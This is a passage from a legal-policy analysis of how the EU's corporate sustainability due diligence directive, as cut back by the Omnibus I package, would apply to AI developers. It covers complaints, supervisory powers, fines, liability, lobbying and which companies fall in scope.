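These rules apply only to business partners. The directive has no equivalent last resort for a company's own activities. According to the 2024 recitals, the company should be able to end any harm they cause. That is realistic for an unsafe workshop but less so for a model whose weights someone has already copied. An AI developer's duties would therefore be much more useful before a release than after one.

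### Remedy, consultation and complaints

Under Article 12, a company that caused harm, alone or jointly, must provide remediation. It must bring the people affected as close as possible to the situation they would have been in without the harm, in proportion to its part in causing it. If the developer's deadlines helped cause the forced labour, it might have to pay part of the workers' recruitment fees and lost earnings. If the manufacturer alone was responsible, the developer may contribute voluntarily or press the manufacturer to pay.

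Article 13 requires the company to consult stakeholders when it identifies and ranks harm, draws up action plans, and decides on a remedy. Stakeholders include workers, their unions, and people whose rights or interests the company's products or operations could directly affect. The company must protect them from retaliation, but factory workers without passports may still be afraid to speak. Where proper consultation isn't reasonably possible, the company must also consult experts. A developer assessing a pandemic risk similarly cannot consult everyone who might be infected, so it would presumably have to consult biosecurity experts.

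Outsiders can also approach the company directly. Article 14 provides for complaints from people who are affected or reasonably believe they might be, their legitimate representatives, and unions representing workers in the chain of activities. Complainants can ask for follow-up and must be given reasons for the company's conclusion. If the harm is severe, they can meet company representatives at an appropriate level. Anyone can submit information through a separate channel, anonymously or confidentially, but the company does not have to report back.

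If a complaint is well-founded, the law treats the company as having identified the harm, and the company must act on it. If a union had sent the developer copies of the workers' loan agreements, the developer could no longer excuse inaction by citing the limits of its own search. A researcher who showed that a model's filters could be bypassed might create the same duty, provided that the researcher had reasonable grounds to fear being among the victims.

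Article 15 requires the company to assess at least every five years whether its measures work. An AI developer may release many models in that time, but the company must also reassess without undue delay after a significant change, or when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its measures no longer work or that new risks may arise. The Council's 2024 recitals give new products, and production with technology that could do more harm, as examples of significant change. A new model with stronger biological capabilities would seem to qualify. A series of small updates is a harder case, because a company might never treat any one of them as significant.

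Under Article 16, the company must also publish an annual statement on its due diligence, unless it already reports under the CSRD. Under Article 5, it must keep, for at least five years, records of its due diligence actions.

### What authorities can do before anyone is hurt

Each member state must appoint at least one independent supervisory authority. Under Article 25, the authority can demand information, open an investigation on its own initiative and carry out inspections, normally with advance warning. If it finds a breach that can be remedied, it must give the company an appropriate period to do so. It can also order the company to take or stop an action, and impose a fine.

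None of this requires proof that someone has been harmed. A developer that never scoped its supply chain would be in breach even if every factory in it treated workers well. Similarly, an authority could in principle act against a developer that had not assessed the risk of biological misuse, or order it to change how it distributes a model. Such orders are the directive's strongest tool against a catastrophe because they do not depend on the company's ability to pay for the damage.

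Article 25(5)(c) allows the authority to adopt temporary (interim) measures before it finishes its investigation "in the event of an imminent risk of severe and irreparable harm". If the factory were about to move workers into a building that inspectors considered unsafe, the authority might order the developer to take urgent steps with its supplier.

The CSDDD sets out the power to order interim measures in a single line, so national laws will have to supply most of the detail. EU competition law is more specific. Under the rule for national competition authorities, as reproduced by EU Monitor, an authority can order an interim measure only if the case is urgent, competition is at risk of serious and irreparable harm, and an infringement appears likely at first sight (a prima facie finding). The measure must also be proportionate. National legislators may well add similar conditions to the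 CSDDD's power.

Interim measures can work quickly in the AI industry. According to MLex's *Italy, Brazil's speedy WhatsApp interventions highlight limits of EU rules*, Italy and Brazil used them to suspend Meta's new WhatsApp policy for AI chatbots, while EU law makes it difficult for the Commission to act as fast. Temporarily banning the release of a model would be a much bigger step than suspending a company's terms for its service, and the authority would need convincing evidence within days.

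The meaning of "imminent" could decide such a case. If a launch is planned for Monday, the risk begins on Monday, but the pandemic that might follow is unlikely and could be years away. If the harm itself had to be imminent, an authority could almost never intervene. The text refers to an imminent risk of harm, which slightly favours intervention before the launch, though no court has yet interpreted it. A model that the company uses only internally may have no launch date, and the authority might not know that the model exists.

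The directive requires national authorities to help each other with inspections inside the EU, but it gives them no right to enter the invented developer's offices in the United States. The developer must appoint a representative in the EU to deal with the authority and receive its demands. The authority's practical leverage would come from the developer's EUR 2 billion of business in the EU. An authority used to investigating factories might also lack staff who can interpret a model's test results, although it can exercise its powers together with other authorities.

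#### Outsiders and employees

Supervisory authorities often depend on other people to report possible breaches. Under Article 26, anyone with objective reasons to believe that a company is breaking the national rules can submit a "substantiated concern" to any supervisory authority, which passes it on if another authority is responsible. The person doesn't have to complain to the company first or show that they have been harmed. The authority must assess the concern and explain its conclusion. If the person has a legitimate interest under national law, they can ask a court or another independent body to review the authority's actions or failure to act.

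Employees will often have the best evidence of AI risks. Article 30 extends the EU's whistleblower law to reports of breaches of the national due-diligence rules. That law prohibits retaliation, such as dismissal, against people who report breaches they learned of through their work. An engineer who reported that the developer had ignored its own pathogen tests would need to present this as a breach of due diligence, because a report saying only that the model was dangerous might not be enough. The protection may also be of limited help to an engineer employed in California, where US law would normally govern a dismissal.

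Complaints to the company under Article 14 follow a separate procedure. Under the 2024 recitals, an employee may use both this procedure and the company's internal whistleblowing channel only if the harm directly affects the employee and the breach also counts as a harm under the directive.

Article 29 also requires that claimants be able to ask a court for an injunction to stop a breach, including through fast-track proceedings. National law will largely determine who can be a claimant. The factory's workers are clearly affected, but a member of the public who fears a future pandemic could have trouble showing a sufficient personal stake.

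### One fine in numbers

The 3% ceiling on fines applies to the company's net worldwide turnover in the year before the decision, and member states cannot set a higher or lower one. For an ultimate parent company that the directive covers because of its group's size, the ceiling is based on the whole group's turnover. If the invented developer has a worldwide turnover of EUR 8 billion, including its EUR 2 billion in the EU, its maximum fine is EUR 240 million.

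The actual fine would usually be smaller, and the European Commission says the maximum is meant for the most serious violations. Article 27 requires the authority to consider, among other things, how long the breach lasted, how severe the harm was, what the company gained, whether it had broken the rules before and what it did to put things right. If the developer ignored the union's complaint for two years and saved EUR 10 million by keeping the cheap supplier, but then repaid the workers, the authority might choose a fine of 0.5% of turnover, or EUR 40 million. A company that anticipated this fine would expect to lose money by ignoring the complaint if it thought the chance of being caught was above 25%.

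The maximum fine may not deter a developer from releasing a dangerous model. In the earlier example, releasing the model early earned the developer an extra EUR 200 million. With a maximum fine of EUR 240 million, early release would still pay off on average unless the chance of that fine was above 83%. The expected damage to everyone was EUR 1 billion, more than four times the maximum fine. Turnover is also a poor guide to a model's danger, since a company could train a very capable model before earning much from it.

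When the authority decides to fine a company, it must also publish the decision and keep it public for at least five years, which could worry customers and investors. The breach also counts against the company in any later case. But for a developer trying to release first, an order to wait would probably matter more than the prospect of a fine.

### Compensation after the harm

National law determines whether victims can claim compensation, but Article 29 sets some common rules. Victims must have at least five years to sue, and that period cannot begin until the breach has ended and they know, or should know, about the breach, the harm it did them and who was responsible. This could help victims if the effects of a breach take years to appear.

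Victims also need evidence, and the company usually holds most of it. If they present enough facts to make their claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose specific evidence, including confidential documents. The factory's workers might obtain the developer's audit reports, and victims of an AI-assisted attack its safety tests. The court must keep the request proportionate and prevent a general search of the company's files.

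The workers' claim could still fail for other reasons. Courts in the EU normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, which might not make a customer liable for a supplier's conduct. Under the Omnibus I recitals, member states may give their own due-diligence rules priority in such cases, but they no longer have to. The workers may also need a union or NGO to bring the case, and national law determines whether it can.

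Sinnig and Zetzsche doubt whether combining all the elements of public and private enforcement in one directive is proportionate. They wrote before the EU removed its common liability rules, so their objection is now weaker. The two forms of enforcement also have different functions, because a fine goes to the state and leaves the workers with their debts. In the factory case, private claims could work well because the developer could easily afford the EUR 3.2 million needed to repay all 800 workers' fees.

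Victims cannot be fully compensated when the damage exceeds the company's assets. In the earlier example of a EUR 1 trillion catastrophe and a developer worth EUR 50 billion, victims who received the company's entire value would recover five cents for every euro they lost. They would probably receive much less, because most of an AI developer's value may rest on expected future profits, which would disappear after a catastrophe. If its computers and other property sold for EUR 10 billion and victims received all of it, they would recover one cent per euro. Many of those harmed would also be dead, so their families would have to claim.

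The developer's owners can lose only what the company is worth, so the threat of compensation also gives them little financial reason to spend money on reducing a disaster's damage from EUR 1 trillion to EUR 100 billion. The directive doesn't require companies to hold insurance or set money aside for such losses.

Courts cannot make up for this by awarding more than the actual damage after smaller accidents, because Article 29 prohibits overcompensation through punitive or multiple damages in due-diligence claims. Suppose a model contributed to an attack that did EUR 10 million of damage but could easily have done a thousand times more. A punitive award could make the developer pay for the danger it had created, but under Article 29 it would pay only for the damage that actually occurred, plus any fine.

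## What the Omnibus package cut, and why

The CSDDD entered into force on 25 July 2024. Seven months later, before any company had to comply with it, the European Commission proposed cutting back both the CSDDD and the CSRD in a package called Omnibus I. An omnibus is a law that amends several others at once. Some of the rules described above, such as the limits on questioning suppliers and the 3% ceiling on fines, come from the resulting directive.

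### How the cuts became law

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and central banker, published a report on the EU's competitiveness that criticised the cost of complying with both directives. On 8 November the EU's heads of state and government adopted the Budapest Declaration, which called for a "simplification revolution" and asked for proposals to reduce reporting requirements by at least 25%. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) begins by citing the report and the declaration.

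The Commission presented two proposals on 26 February 2025. One, which only postponed deadlines, became Directive (EU) 2025/794 in less than two months. It gave companies that had not yet started reporting under the CSRD two more years, according to Mondaq's *Simplification In Action*, and delayed the first stage of the CSDDD by one year.

The other proposal changed what companies had to do. The Commission wanted them to focus on their direct business partners unless they had plausible information about harm involving indirect partners. It also wanted to remove the EU's common rule on liability to victims. It did not propose to raise the CSDDD's size thresholds.

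The Council adopted its negotiating position on 23 June. According to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), several governments wanted to keep the duty to have a climate plan and several others wanted to delete it. The compromise would have required companies to adopt a plan and allowed the authorities to advise them on it.

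Parliament took longer to agree. On 22 October the full chamber rejected the position its legal affairs committee had prepared. It adopted a different one on 13 November with the votes of a new coalition of conservative and right-wing parties, according to *Omnibus I* (2026), by the law firm Clifford Chance. The deal negotiators reached on 9 December raised the CSDDD's thresholds and dropped the climate plan altogether. Parliament approved it on 16 December, and the Council on 24 February 2026.

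The final law is broader than the Commission's proposal in one respect. It requires companies to look for harm across their whole chain of activities, while the proposal focused mainly on direct partners.

| Subject | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| CSDDD: EU companies | Over 1,000 employees and EUR 450 million of worldwide turnover | Over 5,000 employees and EUR 1.5 billion of worldwide turnover |
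| CSDDD: non-EU companies | Over EUR 450 million of turnover in the EU | Over EUR 1.5 billion of turnover in the EU |
| CSDDD: number of companies | About 6,000 from the EU and 900 from elsewhere (European Commission) | Perhaps 70% fewer (Clifford Chance) |
| CSDDD: risk assessment | Map the whole chain of activities, then assess the main risks in depth | Scope with information already reasonably available, then assess the most likely and severe harm |
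| CSDDD: contracts | Terminate as a last resort | Suspend as a last resort |
| CSDDD: liability to victims | Common EU rule | National law decides |
| CSDDD: representative actions | States had to let unions and NGOs sue for victims | National law decides |
| CSDDD: maximum fine | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| CSDDD: climate plan | Adopt a plan and put it into effect | No duty |
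| CSDDD: finance | Commission had to review whether to extend the duty to financial services | No review |
| CSDDD: national laws due | 26 July 2026 | 26 July 2028 |
| CSDDD: duties apply | In stages from July 2027 to July 2029 | From 26 July 2029 |
| CSRD: EU companies | Companies above two of three limits (250 employees, EUR 50 million of turnover, EUR 25 million of assets), and smaller listed ones | Over 1,000 employees and EUR 450 million of turnover |
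| CSRD: non-EU groups | Over EUR 150 million of turnover in the EU, and a subsidiary under the CSRD or a branch over EUR 40 million | Over EUR 450 million of turnover in the EU, and a subsidiary or branch over EUR 200 million |
| CSRD: number of companies | Baseline for the estimate | More than 80% fewer, since the European Commission estimated 80% for its milder proposal |
| CSRD: first reports | In stages, for financial years 2024 to 2028 | New thresholds apply from financial year 2027 |

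For a large AI developer that remains covered, the changes to enforcement probably matter most. The hypothetical developer's maximum fine would have been at least EUR 400 million under the 2024 text, and it is now EUR 240 million. A 50% chance of the old maximum would have cancelled out the EUR 200 million gain from an early release, but it now takes an 83% chance of the maximum fine to do so.

The loss of the common liability rule matters more for moderate harm than for a catastrophe, which the developer could not pay for anyway. The developer could easily pay for EUR 100 million of damage from a cyberattack, but national law now determines whether it has to.

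According to CMS's *Final adoption of Omnibus I Directive simplifying CSRD and CSDDD* (2026), the deleted review clause on finance had raised the possibility of extending due diligence to financial services and investment activities. AI developers raise large sums from outside investors, who might have had to examine the dangers of what they were funding under such an extension.

### The arguments for the cuts

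The Commission argued that the two laws were taking effect in a new and difficult situation. Russia's war against Ukraine had raised energy prices, trade tensions were growing, and some other large economies regulated corporate sustainability differently. European companies could therefore face costs that their competitors avoided. This argument is more convincing for competition outside the EU than inside it, because the CSDDD also covers foreign companies with large sales there.

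Supporters of the cuts were also concerned about small suppliers. The CSDDD never applied to small companies directly, but their large customers could pass much of the work on to them. The European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements* (2025) mentions evidence in its recitals that companies were sending suppliers disproportionate requests for information. That is a good reason to limit the requests, as the new law does. It is a weaker reason to exempt a company with 4,000 employees and a turnover of EUR 1 billion, although exempting such companies should also reduce the number of requests. It has almost no bearing on an AI developer's duty to test its own model, since the developer can do that without requesting information from suppliers.

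The European Commission (2025) expected the package to provide more than EUR 6 billion of relief. According to ESG Today's *EU to Exempt 80% of Companies from CSRD Sustainability Reporting Requirements*, the estimate was about EUR 6.4 billion a year in administrative costs, of which EUR 4.4 billion came from the CSRD. That left at most EUR 2 billion for the CSDDD and everything else in the package. Even if all of it came from the CSDDD, the 6,900 companies in the original scope would save an average of about EUR 290,000 each a year, less than 0.1% of the turnover of the smallest of them. Companies could save more, because the estimate leaves out lawsuits and other non-administrative costs, and the final cuts went further than the proposal.

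The Commission argued that companies already knew their national liability rules and would have greater legal certainty under them, although it accepted that the change made the law less uniform. It also conceded that companies no longer required to report might pay less attention to fundamental rights. It expected gains in wealth, employment and innovation in return.

### The arguments against

Some of the people the Commission consulted opposed reopening the CSDDD at all and wanted the Commission to focus on implementing the existing rules. Civil society groups added that companies with progressive policies should not fare worse than others, a reasonable complaint on behalf of companies that had already paid for new systems and staff.

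The Veblen Institute's *Omnibus package* (2025) argued against the cuts on economic grounds, comparing savings of EUR 5 billion with EUR 36.5 trillion of damage that could eventually follow if Europe did not take the energy transition seriously. The comparison is lopsided, because the cuts would cause only a small part of that damage, if any. The underlying point is still sound. The Commission estimated in euros what companies would save, but nobody produced a comparable figure for the harm that due diligence would have prevented. Leaving out that harm could completely change the result when it includes an unlikely but enormous catastrophe.

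In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) said the final deal reduced the burden on companies while preserving the CSDDD's goals. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own proposal, which had listed the adoption of climate plans among the directive's aims, because the final text does not require companies to adopt them.

### Who had access to the lawmakers

In October 2026 the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU published *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), a study of the lobbying behind the package. The study compared the EU's register of lobbyists with a database of the lobby meetings that the Commission and members of Parliament had published. The data covered the Commission from December 2024 and Parliament from July 2024, both up to 1 October 2026.

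A closed roundtable on 6 February 2025 took the place of a public consultation. The Commission released the list of participants only after a formal appeal, 17 months after the event. The list named 110 organisations, of which at least two-thirds represented business and 13 described themselves as NGOs. The participants came from only 12 of the 27 member states. Excluding EU-wide associations, US-linked organisations were as numerous as those from the Netherlands or Spain and outnumbered those from most other member states. Twelve participants were missing from the lobbying register, and the Commission had recorded one only as a "grocery retail company".

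The meeting records show a similar imbalance. Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner in charge of simplification, disclosed 12 meetings with lobbyists between taking office and presenting the package. A third were with organisations based outside the EU or representing US business. Jörgen Warborn, who led Parliament's work on the file, met US-linked organisations in 2025 more often than those from any other country, including his native Sweden. Small businesses and their associations accounted for less than 4% of the meetings held by the two men and Dombrovskis's staff, although relief for them was a main justification for the package.

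The roundtable list is strong evidence of who was invited. The meeting counts are harder to interpret because they continue for months after the law was adopted and omit unpublished contacts. Kergueno and colleagues speak of a risk of "policy capture", but access doesn't prove influence, and the EU's governments had already demanded simplification three months before the roundtable. More direct evidence comes from ExxonMobil, which met Dombrovskis the day before the roundtable and later claimed that the CSDDD had been "modified because of our advocacy". However, a company may exaggerate its own influence.

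It is unclear whether AI or technology companies lobbied on the package. ExxonMobil is the only company that Kergueno and colleagues name in their key findings. Technology companies also belong to general business associations, which could have lobbied for them without mentioning AI. Technology companies stood to gain from lower fines and less liability, but that doesn't show that they lobbied.

### The finding of maladministration

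Under its "Better Regulation" rules, the Commission normally assesses the impact of an important proposal and holds a public consultation of at least 12 weeks. It did neither for Omnibus I, citing the "critical urgency" of competitiveness. Civil society organisations complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates how EU institutions behave. She examined the case with two others, on migration and farming, and on 25 November 2025 found that the shortcomings in the three cases together amounted to maladministration.

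The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025) contains several findings about Omnibus I:

- The Commission had not adequately justified the urgency. Its website and supporting documents described simplification as a "priority", which the Ombudsman did not consider the same thing.
- The only record of the decision to skip the impact assessment was an email from a senior official, which gave no reason.
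- The Commission could not explain how it had chosen the participants for its February 2025 meetings, most of whom represented industry.
- Its own departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft. The usual period is ten working days, or 48 hours in urgent cases.
- It had no clear record of checking the proposal against the EU's climate targets, as the European Climate Law requires.

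The Commission replied that the rules were not legally binding and allowed exceptions. It argued that it had to act quickly because companies would soon have to comply with the existing requirements. It also pointed out that all the departments had commented in time, and that both directives had gone through impact assessments when it first proposed them. The complainants answered, persuasively, that if circumstances had changed so much that the EU had to rewrite an untested law, the Commission could hardly rely on those assessments, which predated the change and had supported a broader law.

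The Regulatory Scrutiny Board tested the original directive more strictly than the cuts, which came with no impact assessment for it to examine. But even a full assessment of the Commission's proposal would have missed the largest reduction in the CSDDD's scope, because the higher thresholds weren't in the proposal.

In February 2026 the Commission promised to record and explain future exceptions and to consider clearer criteria for urgency, but maintained that Omnibus I had been urgent. In April it published criteria that included a "political context creating a need for urgent action". The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) calls this too vague. Anjinho also noted that the promise to keep records seemed to cover only requests from the Commission's departments, although the Omnibus request had come from the Commission's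 leadership. She closed the case on 23 June, unsure whether the new rules would solve the problem.

The same criteria could help strengthen the law. A serious AI accident would easily count as a crisis, and the Commission could then propose new duties for developers just as quickly and perhaps with as little evidence.

### Pressure from abroad

The United States opposed the CSDDD partly because it covers what American companies do outside Europe. According to García Esteban (2026), in *EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed*, the EU committed in the 2025 Turnberry trade deal with the United States to ensuring that the directive would not unduly restrict transatlantic trade. He also describes pressure from China, where new rules restrict the supply-chain information that European companies need for due diligence.

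Energy exporters had different leverage, because Europe needed their gas to replace Russian supplies. In December 2024 Qatar's energy minister threatened to stop selling gas to the EU if it fined his country's exporter under the directive. In October 2025 he and his US counterpart jointly urged European leaders to repeal or rewrite the directive. The higher thresholds probably did little for exporters this large, since their EU sales can exceed EUR 1.5 billion. They had more to gain from the lower fines and the deletion of the climate plan.

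The effect of this pressure is hard to separate from that of domestic demand for cuts. The Budapest Declaration came before the Turnberry deal, so European governments wanted simpler rules anyway. But in the declaration they called for less reporting, especially by small companies, and did not call for the EU to drop its liability rule or its climate plans. Foreign pressure may have influenced how far the cuts went more than whether they happened.

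American opposition has continued despite the cuts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Joint Trade Association Letter to Senate Leadership re EU CSDDD* (2026), published on 13 November, calls the amended directive a threat to the American economy and US sovereignty.

### The state of national law in late 2026

Member states have until 19 March 2027 to adopt the changes to the CSRD. In November 2026 most were still drafting legislation, while Finland, Croatia and Slovenia were further ahead, according to Legal 500's *ESG Insights* (2026). Mondaq's *Corporate Update October 2026* (2026) reports that Ireland plans to finish by the end of the year. The revised reporting standards entered into force on 10 November.

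The CSDDD's later deadline of July 2028 gives national parliaments more time to decide on liability. Rühl (2026), in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, argues that they should let victims claim damages for breaches of due diligence, even though EU law no longer requires it, and ensure that victims can pursue these claims effectively in European courts. A country might hesitate if it fears that companies will prefer a neighbour with weaker rules. If the invented developer comes under Irish law, Ireland's choice could determine whether victims of its model can rely on the directive.

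National parliaments will also decide how strong the supervisory authorities are in practice. In September 2026, lawyers at ClientEarth and the policy group Frank Bold published recommendations for putting the amended directive into national law. *Corporate Environmental and Climate Due Diligence and Reporting in the EU* (Van den Berghe, Riccardi et al., 2026) has separate chapters on the authorities' independence, powers and resources.

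The Commission must publish its first guidelines on due diligence by July 2027, a year later than it proposed in February 2025. Practitioners, lawyers and academics have already urged it to prevent further delays (Business and Human Rights Centre, *BHR practitioners, lawyers and academics call on EU to avoid further delays*). If the Commission meets the deadline, companies should still have two years to study the guidelines before their duties begin. The first general review of the directive is due by July 2031 and no longer has to cover the rules on liability and penalties.

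The Ombudsman's finding does not affect the validity of the Omnibus I Directive, which only the EU's Court of Justice can annul. The normal period for asking the Court directly to annul it ended in May 2026. A national court could still ask the Court whether the directive is valid, for example if a victim's claim failed because of the amendments. Since the duties start only in July 2029, such a case could take years to arise.

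## Which AI companies and activities are covered

The CSDDD applies to an AI developer only if it is large enough and has a legal form the directive covers. It then covers the company's own activities, those of its subsidiaries, and some of those of its business partners. The directive may therefore apply to a company but not to the activity that caused a particular harm.

### The size test

The directive now covers an EU company only if it has more than 5,000 employees and more than EUR 1.5 billion in worldwide turnover. It covers a non-EU company with more than EUR 1.5 billion in EU turnover, regardless of its number of employees. The hypothetical developer has only 4,000 employees but is covered because it is American. If it were French, it would not be covered, whatever its turnover.

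According to the Council's 2024 recitals, lawmakers treated foreign companies differently because the directive's definition of an employee rests on EU law and doesn't transfer easily to other countries. Authorities would therefore struggle to count a foreign company's staff. The recitals treat EU turnover as a proxy for a company's effects on the EU's internal market, and under international law those effects justify applying EU rules to a company based elsewhere. The European Commission's FAQ, *Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence* (2024), adds that many foreign companies don't have to report how many people they employ. The Commission considered the turnover test much narrower for foreign companies because only their EU turnover counts.

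The lack of an employee test for non-EU companies may matter more in the AI industry. A company exactly at both EU thresholds has a turnover of EUR 300,000 per employee. A successful AI developer can have far more, since serving additional customers mostly takes more computers rather than more staff. An EU developer with 2,000 employees and EUR 10 billion of turnover would be exempt, while an American competitor with the same figures would be covered once it made more than 15% of its sales in the EU.

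An American developer might try to avoid the directive by putting its group under a new Dutch parent company. If the group had 4,000 employees and made all its European sales through EU subsidiaries, it would fall below the employee threshold. Its American companies would not be covered either, as long as none of them earned more than EUR 1.5 billion in the EU on its own account. The tax cost of such a move could easily exceed the cost of due diligence. Still, the Commission's 2031 review must assess whether companies can circumvent the directive.

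Lower thresholds apply to companies that earn royalties from franchises and licences in the EU. A non-EU company must have more than EUR 75 million in royalties and more than EUR 275 million in turnover in the EU. The agreements must also ensure a common identity, a common business concept and uniform methods, as in a hamburger chain. A business that pays for access to an AI model normally keeps its own name and methods, so this rule would seldom apply to an AI developer.

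### Which financial years count

The directive applies to a company only if it meets the conditions in two consecutive financial years, and stops applying only after the company misses them for two. For an EU company, the test uses the last year for which it has adopted accounts or should have done so. The duties begin on 26 July 2029, so a company that reports by calendar year would normally look at 2027 and 2028.

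For a non-EU company, Article 2 refers to turnover in "the financial year preceding the last financial year". In 2029, the last full year will be 2028, so the relevant year is 2027, and the two-year rule adds 2026. On this reading, foreign developers' EU sales in 2026 will help decide whether they have duties in 2029. The Council's 2024 recitals instead mention "each of the last two financial years", which would mean 2027 and 2028. The article is the binding text, so 2026 and 2027 seem the safer answer. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so for Microsoft the article's wording gives the years ending in June 2027 and June 2028.

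These rules delay coverage of a company that grows quickly. If a non-EU developer's EU turnover first passed EUR 1.5 billion in 2028 and stayed above that level, the directive would apply to it from January 2031 under the article, or January 2030 under the recitals. A developer can release several generations of models in that time.

### Seven developers

A non-EU developer with a worldwide turnover of EUR 20 billion would reach the threshold of EUR 1.5 billion in EU turnover if 7.5% of its sales came from the EU. For a developer with a turnover of EUR 60 billion, the share is 2.5%. The EU produces roughly a sixth of the world's economic output, and a developer whose sales followed the same pattern would reach the threshold at about EUR 9 billion of worldwide turnover.

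| Developer | Evidence | Probable position in July 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | Accounts for 2024: USD 350 billion of revenue, USD 102 billion of it from Europe, the Middle East and Africa | Inside |
| Microsoft | Accounts for the year to June 2025: USD 282 billion, about USD 137 billion of it from outside the United States | Inside |
| Meta | Accounts for 2024: USD 165 billion, about USD 38 billion of it from Europe | Inside |
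| OpenAI | Estimates only: annualised revenue in the tens of billions of dollars | Very probably inside |
| Anthropic | Estimates only: annualised revenue in the tens of billions of dollars | Very probably inside |
| Mistral (France) | Far fewer than 5,000 employees | Outside unless it grows enormously |
| DeepSeek (China) | No known figure for EU sales; offers its models for free download | Probably outside |

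The three largest companies don't report EU revenue separately, but they exceed the threshold by so much that this hardly matters. At USD 1.20 to the euro, the threshold is USD 1.8 billion, less than 2% of Alphabet's revenue from its European region and less than 5% of Meta's.

Most of that revenue comes from advertising and ordinary software, but the test counts all of it. Once the parent company qualifies, its duty extends to its subsidiaries' operations. Alphabet would therefore have to examine the work of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory in London, even if the laboratory sold nothing in the EU. A specialist AI developer is covered only if its revenue from AI alone reaches EUR 1.5 billion. A laboratory funded entirely by investors, with no customers, would be exempt however capable its models were.

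The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are less certain. They are mostly run rates, which multiply a recent month's sales by twelve, so for a growing company they exceed what it earned over the past year. They also don't show where the customers are. Sales through other companies can be hard to assign to a country. If a Spanish business buys access to a model through an American cloud platform, which then pays the developer, the developer might argue that its own sale took place in the United States. The law firm Linklaters' *EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026) advises groups to include EU turnover from distribution, licensing and other indirect channels when they check their position. Counting the Spanish sale as EU turnover would also fit the idea that turnover is a proxy for effects on the EU market.

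The directive could cover some Chinese AI developers and not others, depending on their European turnover. DeepSeek's free downloads produce no turnover, so millions of Europeans could use its models without bringing it under the directive. ByteDance, which also trains AI models, is probably covered, mainly because it owns TikTok, whose European business earns several billion dollars a year.

When a private company publishes no EU turnover figures, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the directive covers it. If it is covered, the company or its EU representative must notify the supervisory authority. Member states will also exchange turnover data through a secure system, and their network of authorities must publish an indicative list of the non-EU companies covered.

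### Nonprofit parents and comparable legal forms

Outside finance, the directive applies to legal persons in one of the forms listed in EU accounting law, mainly limited liability companies and certain partnerships. A foreign company must have a comparable form to be covered. An ordinary American corporation does. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, a form that almost certainly qualifies too because it has shareholders and can pay them profits, although its directors must also consider a stated public purpose.

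A nonprofit without shareholders, such as the OpenAI Foundation, is harder to compare with anything on the list. The foundation has controlled OpenAI's operating company since a restructuring in October 2025, but it is probably not a "company" in the directive's sense. The rules for groups apply to the ultimate parent company, which the directive defines as a company that controls others and "is not controlled by another company". If the foundation isn't a company, the operating company meets that definition, and an authority would measure the group's turnover there. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic, where a trust appoints members of the board.

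The foundation would have no due-diligence duties of its own. An authority could order the operating company to delay a model, but it would have no clear power over the foundation's directors, even if they had the final say on releases. If a developer did all its work inside a nonprofit, the whole organisation would probably be exempt. The 2031 review must consider whether to extend the law to other legal forms.

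Under the directive, an ultimate parent can also ask the authority for an exemption if its main activity is holding shares and it takes no management, operational or financial decisions for the group. An EU subsidiary then carries out the duties in the parent's place, provided that it is given the necessary means and legal authority. The parent remains jointly liable. This exemption would be of little use to an AI group whose parent decides which models to train and release.

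American developers often sell in Europe through an Irish subsidiary, which makes it unclear which member state is responsible for them. Article 2 assigns a company to the member state where it has a branch, an office that belongs to the same legal person. A subsidiary is a separate company, so an American parent with an Irish subsidiary and no branch would fall under the member state where it earns most, perhaps Germany. The European Commission's 2024 answers mention subsidiaries as well as branches, which would point to Ireland. The article should prevail over those answers, so a victim's right to sue might depend on German rather than Irish law.

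### What a developer does itself

The directive doesn't define a company's "own operations", but in ordinary usage the term includes work that the company's staff do with equipment it owns or rents. Training a model, testing it, and using it internally to write software or conduct research all fit this description. They still count if the developer rents computers from a cloud company, because the developer decides what to do with them. If the invented developer's researchers lost control of an unreleased model, the resulting harm would arise from the company's own operations on any reading of the term.

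Design is almost as clearly covered, since Article 10 may require a company to change design and distribution practices in its own business. The developer itself chooses the training data, builds the filters and decides who gets access.

According to the European Commission, the duty covers these activities wherever the company or its partners are located. The hypothetical developer's due diligence would have to cover its research in California, even if that research had no connection with its European customers.

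Some businesses want a narrower approach. In response to the European Commission's *Open Public Consultation on the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive Guidelines* (2026), the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU said that companies should be able to consider a link with the EU when they map their partners and rank harms. That might be a sensible way to narrow a search through thousands of suppliers, but it could let an AI developer rank a model it uses only in the United States last, even though an escaped model or a pandemic could still reach Europe. The directive allows ranking only by severity and likelihood, so guidelines that accepted the Chamber's view would be hard to reconcile with it.

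### Chips, data centres and data workers

On the supply side, the chain of activities includes what business partners do in connection with a company's goods or services, from extracting raw materials to developing the finished service. For the invented developer, this means the makers of its chips and servers, the operators of its data centres, and firms whose workers label data or rate a model's answers. It also includes more distant suppliers, such as the mines that produce metals for the servers.

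Before the EU adopted the 2026 amendment, BSR, an organisation that advises companies on sustainability, listed the harms that technology companies should expect to find in their supply chains. These included poor working conditions for content moderators and data workers, forced or child labour in electronics, and the environmental effects of data centres. BSR argued that technology companies had so far paid more attention to the effects of their products than to their suppliers, and that the directive would force them to examine their suppliers too.

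Most of these harms are unrelated to catastrophic risk, but a few suppliers could affect it. Thieves might copy a model's weights from a badly secured data centre. A contractor hired to test a model's knowledge of pathogens might handle the results carelessly. Hosting and testing both relate to the developer's service, so the developer would have to consider them when it looks for the most severe and most likely harm.

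The suppliers have much less to examine downstream. A chip maker covered by the directive must consider how its distributors behave but not what customers train on the chips. A cloud company sells a service, so its chain of activities doesn't include its customers. Neither company would have to check whether a laboratory with weak safeguards was using its equipment to build a dangerous model, unless the supplier's own decisions counted as the source of the harm.

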